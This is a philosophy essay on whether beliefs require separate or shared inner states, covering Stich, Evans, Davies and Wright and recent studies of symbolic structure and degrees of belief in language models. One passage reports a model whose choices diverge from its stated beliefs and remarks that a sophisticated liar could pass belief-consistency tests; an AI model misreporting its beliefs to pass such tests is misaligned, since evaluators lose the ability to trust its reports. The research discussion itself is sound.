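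Clark has also proposed a test that does not involve looking inside. A belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have called without believing there was a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that the test fails when another belief could have led to the same action. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly rule out the belief about the train as a cause. The objection is correct, but it counts against Clark's test, not against separate causes. In the two-weight network, we found the idle record by measuring its contribution directly, without asking what would have happened if it had been missing.

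### Did folk psychology promise separate causes?

Other critics deny step 1. Egan accepts that folk psychology treats beliefs as inner causes, but argues that it has no commitments about how the brain realises them. Jackson and Philip Pettit defended folk psychology similarly. They held that a belief need not be a separate state in the brain, because it can explain an action by ensuring that some suitable state is present to cause it. Pettit's example is a closed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. Particular molecules break the glass, but the temperature explains the crack because it made it almost certain that some molecules would break it. This view resembles the account of dispositions that Jackson gave with Prior and Pargetter.

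According to Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Clark goes further and rejects the idea that folk psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. To exclude robots that run on look-up tables, Clark adds that a believer must be able to recognise its own past mistakes in applying a concept and must have conscious experiences involving that concept. Neither condition requires a separate state for each belief. Stich replies that his cat probably can't recognise such mistakes, yet his family is sure that it has beliefs.

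Stich also complains that philosophers, himself included, had been making claims about what ordinary people think without doing any research. Curry later reviewed the psychological evidence and found no sign that people picture beliefs as working parts of a mechanism, which gives some support to the critics of step 1. But the review does not directly address the case of Clouseau. Many people would surely say that he was relying on one belief and not the other, and a defender of folk psychology needs to explain what makes this true.

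Stich is an unexpected critic of step 4. Astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about a great deal, but the planets they described exist. Similarly, beliefs could still exist even if folk psychology is badly wrong about them. Ramsey and colleagues had admitted that deciding when a false theory's entities do not exist is "a judgment call". By the time he replied to Clark, Stich had come to think that there is often no fact to judge, and that eliminativism is probably neither true nor false.

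### What the argument says about a single state

The argument concerns whether different beliefs have different states, whereas single-state unity concerns whether the many dispositions that go with one belief share one underlying state. Network A cannot help settle the second question because it has only one disposition for each sentence, which is to give a high or low output when it receives that sentence. It cannot complete "Dogs have ...", pick fur from a list or use the fact that dogs have fur in an inference.

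Suppose we gave the network a second output unit that completes sentences. We could connect both outputs to the same four hidden units, or give each output its own set of four and train the two sets separately. Storage would be distributed in both designs. But damage to the shared units could disrupt both judging and completing, while with separate units we could destroy one ability without affecting the other. We can't tell which design a network has just from knowing that it is distributed.

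Conversely, a mind that stored redundant copies of each belief could satisfy propositional modularity without having single-state unity. So even if Ramsey, Stich and Garon are entirely right, they have refuted only the demand that each belief have its own state. A tangle of connections could still meet the weaker demand for a common basis.

### Symbols that nobody built in

In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, published evidence in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that neural networks represent sentences and other structures by combining *fillers* with *roles*. In "Cats chase dogs", for example, "cats" is a filler in the role of subject. A network that only added up one list of numbers for each word could not distinguish this sentence from "Dogs chase cats".

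Smolensky had proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. It gives each filler and each role a list of numbers, and combines them by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. If "cats" is (2, 3) and "subject" is (1, 4), then "cats as subject" consists of the products 2, 8, 3 and 12. The code for a whole sentence is the sum over all its pairs, adjusted to fit the network's own way of arranging numbers:

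E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here E is the code for the sentence, each f is a filler, the matching r is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b make the adjustment.

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. They guess which fillers and roles a network uses, then train the formula to reproduce the network's activations. They then replace the real activations with the formula's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer. In small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters, the replacement preserved at least 97 per cent of answers on average for every combination of task and network design. The replacement did badly when the formula recorded which letters were present but not their positions.

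The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. With the best choice of roles, replacing the activations for the variable parts of the input at every layer kept accuracy within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's. The team also edited single items. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for "polite" as a description of the object and added the code for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the edits worked as intended about 90 per cent of the time.

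Each edit changes every number in the activations it applies to, yet it alters one item of content and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. The two-weight network did the same on a tiny scale. This is strong evidence that information can be spread across a whole network and still have separate parts. But the edits concern sentences and sums that the model is currently reading. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's point about kangaroos still applies, because a standing belief would have to be in the weights, and other experiments would have to show where language models store facts.

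McCoy and colleagues reject the view that neural networks let us eliminate symbols from theories of thought, since editing the symbols changes what the model does. They also reject Fodor's view that a successful network must simply implement a symbol system. One reason is that about a tenth of the edits failed, but this is not strong evidence, because some failures may be due to the researchers' guesses about roles. Their other reason is more convincing. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from a language model's activations at the final full stop. It reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences correctly from the activations in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 per cent from the formula's approximation of those activations, although it had never trained on the approximations. This suggests that the activations contain a noisy version of a symbolic structure, and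 that the formula removes the noise. McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them.

They make no strong claims about brains, which were the subject of the 1990 argument. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) uses evidence about neurons to reach a similar middle position about brains. Piccinini argues that this evidence rules out Fodor's original theory, that the brain processes digital symbols as a computer does, but supports language-like representations in a non-digital form.

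The 2026 results bear most directly on shared-part unity, not on whether each belief has a single state behind it. McCoy and colleagues also tested the formula by withholding certain combinations while fitting it, so that the fitting data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. In most cases, the formula still predicted the missing combinations far better than it could have if the network gave each one an unrelated code. The same part for "scientist" apparently contributes to the network's code whether the word is a subject or an object.

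## Davies' demand for a common cause

McCoy and colleagues looked for parts that a network reuses in many combinations. The British philosopher Gareth Evans asked in 1981 what would show that a person's understanding of language has reusable parts. Martin Davies turned Evans' answer into a general condition on causes, and later argued that anyone who can think must meet it.

### A language of a hundred sentences

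Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If a names John, b names Harry, F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", then "aF" means that John is bald and "bG" means that Harry is happy.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, uses this language to compare two theories of what its speakers know:

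- T1 lists the 100 sentences and gives the meaning of each.
- T2 has 21 axioms, or basic statements. Ten give the meanings of the names and ten give those of the predicates. The last one states that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to the thing named.

The two theories agree on what every sentence means, so asking speakers what sentences mean can't show us which theory they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes a similar puzzle from W. V. Quine. Boys at two Danish schools learn English from different grammars, which count exactly the same sentences as correct. They all end up speaking alike, and their speech fits both grammars, but each grammar guides only half of them. Asking Evans' speakers which theory they use wouldn't help either, because few people can state the rules of their own language. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit.

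Evans proposed that the two theories imply different things about causes. A speaker who tacitly knows T2 has 20 internal states, one for each name and predicate. Understanding a sentence involves two of these states, and each state helps explain how the speaker understands ten sentences. A speaker who tacitly knows T1 has 100 states, one for each sentence. Evans called these states dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense, in which ascribing a disposition means ascribing an underlying state that causes the behaviour. Armstrong understood dispositions in much the same way.

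The difference should show in how speakers learn. Suppose a learner has mastered the ten sentences about John and the ten about baldness, 19 in all because "aF" is in both groups. Those sentences contain every word in the language, so someone with a state for each word could understand the other 81 without further teaching, whereas someone with a list would have to learn them one by one. Speakers should also differ in what they lose through illness or forgetting. A speaker who loses the state for "a" will stop understanding all ten sentences about John, but a speaker with a list could lose "aF" and keep "aG".

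Evans thought that a good enough theory of the brain would settle which states a speaker has. Wright thinks this is the wrong way round, because we would use the evidence about learning and loss to decide which theory of the brain to accept.

### Why Davies added revision

Learning and loss are less useful for separating theories that are more alike. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a theory, T3, that has only 20 axioms. T3 has no separate axiom for joining names to predicates, because it builds that information into the axiom for each predicate. Its axiom for F states that a name followed by F makes a true sentence if the thing named is bald. In 1987 Davies argued that a difference of five per cent in the number of axioms could matter, because speakers would revise their understanding differently.

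Suppose speakers have misunderstood the language, and joining a name to a predicate really describes how things used to be. A speaker with T2 could correct their interpretation of all 100 sentences by changing one state, while a speaker with T3 would have to change ten. If the speaker with T3 discovered that "aF" means that John used to be bald, they might correct their interpretation of the ten sentences that contain F and go on misunderstanding the other 90.

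Davies also described a speaker whose losses would mislead us. This speaker stores the meanings of the 100 sentences separately, in a grid of memory cells with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells need two kinds of nutrient to keep working, and we can imagine one flowing along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to the row for the name a fails, the speaker stops understanding all ten sentences about John. Evans would expect that loss from someone with T2, but this speaker has a list. In Davies' diagnosis, the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells. If the speaker learned that a names Jack and not John, the nutrients would not help to correct the ten entries.

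The blog post raises the question of why there couldn't be a similar story about revision, and one is easy to invent. The speaker could have an updating mechanism that, whenever one entry in a row changes, makes the matching change in the other nine. The speaker would then revise exactly as someone with T2 might, while still understanding each sentence by consulting its own cell. The ten corrections would have a common cause, but the ten acts of understanding would not. So even a perfect pattern of revision is evidence, not proof, of the kind of common cause Davies wanted.

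Davies' general requirement is that the causal structure inside the speaker mirror the logical structure of the theory. As Heal (1994) explains in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, the speaker must have a separate internal element for each statement in the theory, and that element must help produce the beliefs that the theory derives from the statement.

Heal argues that this mirror constraint is easy to satisfy. Suppose some people carried a spare heart, on which unconscious mechanisms ran experiments. When they wondered what would happen to a friend's heart after three flights of stairs, the answer "120 beats per minute" would come to mind. The size of the spare heart, its layout and the resilience of its muscle would each affect a whole class of answers, and an illness that changed one of these features would change only that class. By the mirror constraint, these people would have a tacit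 theory of hearts just because they had a heart to consult.

The example gives good reason to think that the common cause need not resemble a stored sentence. But the spare heart might fail a test of whether it changes in response to new evidence. If its owner read in a reliable textbook that other people's hearts beat more slowly than the spare one, the spare heart would keep beating at the same rate.

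### Two readers

Davies also illustrated his condition with reading aloud. Suppose that every string consists of one of five consonants, then one of five vowels, then one of five other consonants. There are 125 such strings, including "bat", "hen" and the meaningless "fep". Fifteen rules, each linking one letter to its sound, are enough to pronounce them all. Each string uses three rules, and each rule applies to 25 strings.

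Two readers, Syst and List, pronounce all 125 strings in the same way. Syst has an internal state for each of the 15 rules, while List has memorised 125 separate facts. They differ in how they learn, forget and revise:

| What happens | Syst | List |
|---|---|---|
| A new string turns up whose letters are familiar from other strings | Reads it at first sight | Has to learn it separately |
| One internal state stops working | Has trouble with 25 strings | Has trouble with one string |
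| The letter "b" turns out to have a different sound | Changes one state | Has to change 25 entries |

Syst and List both fit the pattern that strings beginning with "b" get a pronunciation beginning with the b sound. In Syst, one state helps to explain all 25 cases. In List, each case has its own entry, even if the entries follow the pattern because one teacher supplied them all. Davies calls a process *causally systematic*, relative to a pattern, if the transitions that fit the pattern have a common causal explanation. The common cause must be at work in the reader now, so List's teacher doesn't count.

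### Knowing a rule and believing a fact

Evans and Davies offered this condition as an account of tacit knowledge, not of belief. Evans thought the two were different kinds of state, and Wright explains why with the example of a rat. A rat that has been ill after eating a certain food will avoid it, and we might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person who believes this might avoid the food, keep it from their family, give it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on their desires and other beliefs. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it has a belief adds nothing to saying that it once fell ill and now stays away.

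Tacit knowledge of what *a* means is more like the rat's state. It affects only how the speaker understands sentences containing *a*, and a change in the speaker's desires would not give it another use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three other differences Davies drew between tacit and ordinary knowledge: people are not conscious of what they know tacitly, they may not have the concepts needed to state it, and they cannot combine it with their other knowledge to draw new conclusions. The traveller's belief that Paris is the capital of France differs from tacit knowledge in all these respects.

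The condition also concerns shared-part unity, because it asks for one state behind the pronunciation of many strings. Single-state unity concerns whether the same state lets Syst read "bat" aloud, spell it and notice that it rhymes with "hat". Syst might use one set of 15 rules for reading and another for spelling, so that damage to the first would leave the second intact. List might have a single entry for "bat" that it uses for all three tasks. Syst would then have shared-part unity without single-state unity, and List would have the reverse.

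Even so, Evans' contrast with the rat suggests a reason to expect the dispositions behind an ordinary belief to have some shared causes. He wrote that a belief state must "be at the service of many distinct projects", and there is no end to these projects. The traveller could use the fact about Paris to write a crossword clue, settle a bet or make a joke about French politics. A finite mind cannot have a separate mechanism for every possible project, so it must have something general that it can apply to new ones.

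This seems to me a better argument for sharing than Armstrong's or Fodor's, but it still doesn't show that belief requires a single state. It rules out a believer made up only of narrow, single-purpose mechanisms. It allows the traveller with six records if the record used for inference is general, since new projects can draw on that one while the other five handle routine tasks. It would also allow two general records, one for speech and one for other action.

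### Wright's objections

Wright asks why evidence about learning and loss should favour T2 at all. A theorist could keep T1's list of 100 meanings and add claims about causes, for example, that a single brain state helps to explain how the speaker understands every sentence containing *a*. The expanded list would fit the evidence just as well without mentioning what *a* refers to.

According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Alexander Miller replied that a theory is a theory of meaning if the constraints on it ensure that it yields meanings, whatever else it includes. That may be enough to defend the theorist's choice of T2, but it doesn't show that the speaker's internal state carries information about John, which someone like Fodor would need. Davies tried to add this informational element by requiring the right pattern of revision, but the post expresses doubt that he explained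 what makes a process informational and not merely causal. It concludes that tacit knowledge of a theory isn't knowledge of any kind, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts.

Wright also objects that Evans' account has only 20 states for 21 axioms. Someone with Evans' dispositions for names and predicates already understands every sentence that combines them, so the axiom about joining a name to a predicate seems unnecessary. Davies' comparison of T2 and T3 provides an answer. If speakers revise all 100 sentences together, that is a reason to credit them with the extra axiom, but if they revise only ten at a time, T3 describes them better. Which theory fits is an empirical question, and the answer might differ between speakers.

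Wright also complains that Evans' definitions are circular. They define knowing what a name means as being disposed to understand sentences containing it, given that one knows what their predicates mean, and they define knowing what a predicate means in the same way, given that one knows what the names mean. Wright accepts that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding words, but expects more from the description of a disposition. A similar circularity between belief and desire troubled Ryle's followers. Ramsey and Lewis's method might help here too, since it can define all 20 states together.

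Wright preferred to compare speakers with homing pigeons. To understand how pigeons find their way home, we could first write a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into instructions for where to fly, and then ask how the bird's body might carry out that program. The program would have to be finite, because nobody understands how a machine could contain infinitely many independent pieces of information. But Wright saw no reason why each statement in the program should correspond to exactly one state of the bird.

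Miller argued that Wright's proposal presupposes the mirror constraint instead of replacing it. He seems right that some such constraint is necessary. Without one, every program that got the pigeon home would describe the pigeon equally well. But the constraint could be looser than one state per statement. Several states might carry the same rule, just as several records might carry the fact about Paris.

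### Aunty's argument

Davies later applied causal systematicity to thought. Fodor had invented Aunty, an old-fashioned character who disapproved of the language of thought hypothesis. In *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge* (2004), Davies describes her as more likely to favour connectionism and as having some sympathy with the later Wittgenstein, but as fundamentally a follower of Gottlob Frege, who held that thoughts have a structure of their own. Davies claims that her Fregean view lets her argue for the hypothesis she dislikes without relying much on experiments.

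The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thinking involves concepts. To think that Paris is beautiful, a person needs the concepts of Paris and of beauty, and can use each of them in other thoughts.
2. Having a concept involves being ready to draw certain inferences because of their form. Someone with the concept of *and*, for example, will infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold", and will do the same with any other pair of claims.
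3. A person draws inferences because of their form only if the inferences have a common causal explanation. In other words, the process must be causally systematic.
4. A process can be causally systematic only if the internal states that it starts from have something in common for it to respond to. This common property works like a piece of syntax.
5. So anyone who thinks has internal states with syntactic structure, which is to say a language of thought.

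Syst and List help to explain step 3. Someone could memorise, one at a time, that "it is raining and it is cold" permits "it is raining", that "Paris is big and Lyon is small" permits "Paris is big", and so on for an enormous number of sentences. This person would make all the right transitions, but it is natural to say that the form of the sentences plays no part in these transitions. They would be like List, who can pronounce every string that starts with "b" without using any rule about "b".

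In *Knowledge of rules, causal systematicity, and the language of thought*, Schröder (1998) argues that Davies' case for the causal systematicity of thought begs the question. A sceptic can make this objection to step 3. We know from experience that people readily extend an inference to new sentences, which the memoriser could not do. But a mind might extend its inferences to new cases without one mechanism behind them all. To rule that out, Davies needs an argument that inference requires a common cause, not just the ability to generalise.

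Schröder also attacks step 4, arguing that Davies' notion of a syntactic property is too weak to establish a language of thought. A vending machine, for example, treats every one-euro coin alike because the coins all have the same size and weight. Its responses have a common explanation, and the property it detects even correlates with the coins' value, but coins have no grammar. To get from there to a language of thought, Davies would have to show that the common properties belong to reusable parts that combine in many different ways. Step 1 partly supports this, since people do recombine their concepts, but causal systematicity alone doesn't show it.

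If the argument works, connectionism could threaten more than Fodor's psychology. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), Davies describes a tension between connectionist models and our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers. He argues that if human brains turned out to be networks without syntactic structure, people would not have thoughts. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had reached a similar conclusion about beliefs from the claim that networks have no separate state for each belief. Davies' argument depends on the parts that thoughts share, so a network that stored every belief separately, with no parts in common, could avoid their conclusion and still face his.

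The tension may not exist. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that a network can have reusable parts. *Explainability Through Systematicity*, a 2025 article in *Minds and Machines*, also tries to remove the supposed conflict between connectionism and the systematicity of thought, though it addresses the version that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn described. These results and arguments make it more likely that a network could satisfy step 3, but they do not show that step 3 is true.

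Davies discusses another odd consequence of Aunty's argument in *In the armchair, down and out*, which concerns philosophical arguments that seem to reveal what thinking requires. People can know without any experiment that they are thinking. If they could also know from the armchair that thinking requires a language of thought, they could conclude that their own heads contain one without examining a brain. Someone who finds this incredible has a reason to doubt one of the premises. The third seems the most vulnerable to me, because it is the first to move from a claim about reasoning to a claim about mechanisms.

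### Networks and lookup tables

Schröder objects to causal systematicity itself because it groups distributed networks with lookup tables. Suppose a network with hidden units learns to read the 125 strings. Its response to "bat" may come from a mixture of many weights, and its response to "bet" from a somewhat different mixture. If no single component handles "b" in every string, the network seems to lack a common cause for the pattern, so it fails the condition just as List does.

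That is a strange result, because the network may behave much more like Syst. A network trained on 100 of the strings might learn the regularities and pronounce the other 25 correctly. List could not do this, and Block's conversation machine could not reply to a remark that its programmers had left out. A condition that treats all three alike misses this important difference.

Davies could reply that a common cause need not be a single component. A reading network's contribution for "b" might be spread across the network, like the record about fish in the two-weight network, and still be the same in all 25 strings. Subtracting it would disrupt the network's reading of those strings and no others, so the network would meet Davies' condition. Another network might generalise just as well through many overlapping contributions, none of which is present in every case. Schröder's objection would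 still apply to that network.

Schröder proposes revising the condition, and connects the revised version with the idea that one categorical basis can give a thing several dispositions. Schröder also distinguishes whether a rule is psychologically real from whether it is a cause on its own. In the network that generalises through overlapping contributions, for example, the rule for "b" would be a real feature of how the network reads, in that it would predict new pronunciations and errors, even if no part of the network corresponded to that rule alone.

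### Forgetting and revising as dispositions

Syst and List give the same pronunciations for different reasons, and most people would say that only Syst knows the rules. This looks like a problem for anyone who thinks that dispositions settle what a person knows. But a dispositionalist can reply that their dispositions differ. If someone told both readers that the "b" in "bat" has a different sound, Syst would be disposed to change the pronunciation of "bet" and "big" too, while List would change only "bat". They differ in this way now, even if nobody ever corrects them, because their different internal causes give them different dispositions to gain and lose other dispositions.

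The reply is correct, but it needs a limit. Almost any difference between two brains would make some difference to the effects of surgery. If every disposition to respond to surgery counted, no two people would share a belief, and dispositionalism would become a theory about brain structure after all. So the dispositionalist has to say which of these dispositions are part of believing.

The way abilities would be lost through damage does not seem to be part of what belief involves. Heating and cooling might toughen one of two equally fragile glasses and have no effect on the other, but this would not make either glass less fragile now. Similarly, people do not expect someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France to lose any particular set of abilities in a stroke. The pattern of loss is useful evidence about how the traveller's brain works, and Evans used it that way.

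Acquisition is only partly a matter of present dispositions. How someone learned something is a fact about their past, but their readiness to handle new cases is a disposition they have now. That readiness is a large part of what we mean by knowing a rule or having a concept. It matters less for a belief about a particular fact, since knowing that Paris is the capital of France does not help anyone name the capital of Mongolia.

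Revision is the strongest candidate for being part of believing, because people expect beliefs to respond to evidence. If the traveller read that the French government had moved to Lyon and accepted it, we would expect the traveller's statements, inferences and bookings all to change. A traveller who corrected only some of these would be a mixed case, like Ben with the closed bridge. Requiring perfect revision would be too strict, because ordinary people revise imperfectly. But someone whose six dispositions regularly failed to change together after a piece of news would fit the dispositional pattern badly. A dispositionalist can therefore explain much of the appeal of Davies' condition without mentioning inner causes.

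The two approaches differ on whether a traveller with six records and a reliable updating mechanism has a belief about the capital of France. Whenever the traveller accepts news about the capital, the mechanism corrects all six records. It has to keep track of which records go together, but it needs no further record of what the capital is. Someone who extended Davies' condition from rules to the several effects of one belief would say that this traveller fails it, because booking the train and naming the capital still have different causes. A dispositionalist would see no important difference between this traveller and any other believer, since both speak, reason, act and learn in the same way. Only something like a small stroke that left the traveller able to pick Paris from a list but not to book the right train would reveal that the records were separate. It is hard to see why the mere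 possibility of such a stroke should mean that a healthy traveller lacks the belief.

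## Looking from outside for one degree of belief

A small stroke might reveal that a traveller had six separate records, but someone who can only ask questions has to rely on the answers. Language models are unusually easy to question this way. A researcher can give a model the same case many times in fresh conversations, so that no answer can copy an earlier one, and then check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

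Studies that look for belief from outside measure degrees of belief, or how confident a person is of something. A doctor might think it 30 per cent likely, for example, that a patient has kidney disease. Decision theory connects such numbers to action. The probability at which the doctor should order a test depends on how bad it would be to miss the disease and how bad it would be to test needlessly.

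### When a stated probability leaves something out

The simplest way to find a model's degree of belief is to ask for it, but the answer may have little to do with how the model acts. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20b move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model chose to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

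In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's choices. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

Their first test is whether the stated probability contains all the information about the patient that the model uses to make its choices. Suppose a model states a 40 per cent probability of disease for each patient in a large group, but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If those patients have the disease more often than the rest, the model must have based its diagnoses on information that the stated probability doesn't contain.

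Someone who stated random probabilities and then chose at random would pass this test, because the choices would carry no information about the patients. So the second test is whether the model shifts toward the options that are better if the patient is ill as the stated probability of illness rises. Neither test assumes anything about how heavily the model weighs each kind of mistake.

The four models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each faced four medical tasks, and all 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. The failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 per cent for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed,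 six were consistent with choices that never moved the wrong way, and one failed, which was Llama on the task about children with fever.

Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model passes both tests, a roughly rational agent who held the stated belief could have given the same answers. They describe passing as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving that the model holds the belief, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated liar could pass too. Failing shows that the stated number does not by itself guide the model's choices, but a better measurement might find a number that does.

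### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for such a number without assuming that any single answer reveals it. They used three kinds of case:

- a patient's profile, where the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease;
- the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one;
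- a description of a social science experiment, where the unknown is which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

They collected 16 answers per case from each of nine models, using 500 cases of each kind. Three answers gave the probability directly, as a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions between two options. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 came in three framings with four versions each. The model had to screen if the probability was above a given threshold, weigh a missed case against a needless test, or accept or decline a bet that the patient had the disease.

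Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For decision j, they connected z to the chance of a "yes" by this formula:

logit Pr(yes to decision j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when p is one half, negative below that and positive above. βⱼ determines how sharply the model switches from "no" to "yes" as z rises, and αⱼ helps determine where it switches. Stated probabilities are supposed to scatter around z itself, which lets us read z as a probability.

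This formula is deliberately rigid, because a more flexible one could fit any set of decisions with a single number. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible combinations of answers. If we divided the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 intervals and assigned one combination to each, every combination would have a value of z that matched it perfectly, even if the model had made each decision by tossing a coin. But such a z would be useless as a degree of belief, since 0.3000 might go with accepting every bet and 0.3001 with declining them all.

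Smolin and Wilder prevent this by requiring every βⱼ to be positive, so that raising z can never make a "yes" less likely. This rules out most patterns of answers. If a model decides without any randomness, each decision has one switching point, and 13 switching points divide the range into at most 14 parts, so at most 14 of the 8,192 combinations remain possible. If the formula still fits well, the model's answers must be orderly in a way they did not have to be.

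To test the fit, they estimated the α's and β's from one set of cases and made predictions about another. For each case in the second set, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability.

### Betting on kidney disease

The bets show what a degree of belief should do. Suppose that a model can win r points if the patient has the disease and will lose one point if not. With a degree of belief z, its average gain from accepting is z × r − (1 − z). This is positive when z is greater than 1/(r + 1). For a model with z = 0.3, the four bets in the experiment come out as follows:

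| Points to win (r) | Accept if z is above | Average gain at z = 0.3 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.1 | Decline |
| 4 | 20% | 0.5 | Accept |
| 9 | 10% | 2.0 | Accept |
| 19 | 5% | 5.0 | Accept |

The same degree of belief explains both declining the first bet and accepting the second. The other framings have the same thresholds, so a model that accepts the bet at r = 4 should also screen the patient when told to do so at a probability of 20 per cent or more, or when told that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test.

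Because these decisions have known thresholds, Smolin and Wilder could also use a stricter formula with the same α and β for all of them:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold, 1/(r + 1). Suppose that α is zero and z is 0.3. If β is 5, the model accepts the bet at r = 2 about 32 per cent of the time and the bet at r = 4 about 94 per cent of the time. If β is 1, the figures are 46 and 63 per cent. Both models usually make the choice that z favours, but z predicts the choices of the model with the higher β much better.

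### Strong and weak models

For the strongest models, one number predicted the answers well in all three domains. Concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions tended to follow z only loosely, whereas the strong models came close to switching at a fixed value of z.

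Smolin and Wilder then made the task harder by estimating the stricter formula from two of the three framings and predicting decisions in the third. They did the same with the three domains, and finally predicted decisions in which both the framing and the domain were new. Predictions remained accurate for the strongest models, accounting for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation when z came from the model's other decisions, but became much worse for the weaker models.

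One reason is that weaker models responded to the framing. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. A person who dislikes gambling might do the same, so this doesn't show that the models lacked a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even weaker models have something like degrees of belief, but do not hold them as probabilities and apply those to each decision. The strongest models came much closer to doing that. For the best of them, the single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

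*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides some further evidence that a given model turns belief into action in a stable way. Six models assessed the risk in a situation and then chose how cautiously to fly a drone, treat a patient or invest money. Five of them ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception, the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. But each model assessed the risk and chose in the same trial, so its choice may simply have followed the assessment it had just written, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

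To check whether one number is enough, Smolin and Wilder tried giving each case two hidden numbers, and also tried a more flexible link between z and the answers. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. But all 16 questions concern the probability of a single event, and 12 specify a threshold, costs or odds, so the test covers much less than the traveller's six dispositions. The result would be more impressive if the same z also predicted which further conclusions a model drew or which news it treated as surprising.

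### The model or the conversation

If there is a degree of belief here, it is not obvious what has it. It could belong to the model, meaning the trained network with its fixed parameters, or to a single conversation, meaning the network together with the text so far. Millions of conversations can use the same network at once, and the degree of belief might differ between them.

Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about a case without giving a number. They collected five passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each domain, then continued each passage five times, asking for a probability each time. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which passage the answer followed. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same passage would be no more alike than answers that followed different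 ones.

The parameters therefore do not settle a model's degree of belief about a case by themselves, and neither does the conversation. When Smolin and Wilder used answers from one conversation to predict answers in another about the same case, the predictions were usually better than chance, though worse than predictions within the same conversation. The parameters and the case seem to set a range of likely views, which the reasoning then narrows, though not to a single view, since answers to the same question varied even after the same passage.

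Before it has reasoned about a game of Werewolf, the model is like a person who has not yet worked out whether 112 is divisible by 3 and is only disposed to form a belief about it. Unlike the person, the model may reach a different answer each time. It therefore seems more natural to attribute a suspicion about one player to the conversation, but to attribute the belief about the capital of France to the model, since every conversation would presumably agree on it.

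Okcu and colleagues found more direct evidence that the text matters. They gave GPT-OSS-20b reasoning that it had written for a different decision, then forced it to choose a move. Its choices followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing the model's activations during the reasoning had much less effect. So the answers within one conversation may well have a common cause in the reasoning that precedes them. But this doesn't establish that they share an internal state, because one sentence of the reasoning might influence the bets and another the stated probability.

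### Sixteen doctors

Smolin and Wilder have shown that the behaviour of strong models on questions like these fits one variable. They leave open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state, and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A dispositionalist has less reason to deny it. One number that stands in for 16 answers is a real pattern by Dennett's standard, and the formula links belief to choice much as Stalnaker did.

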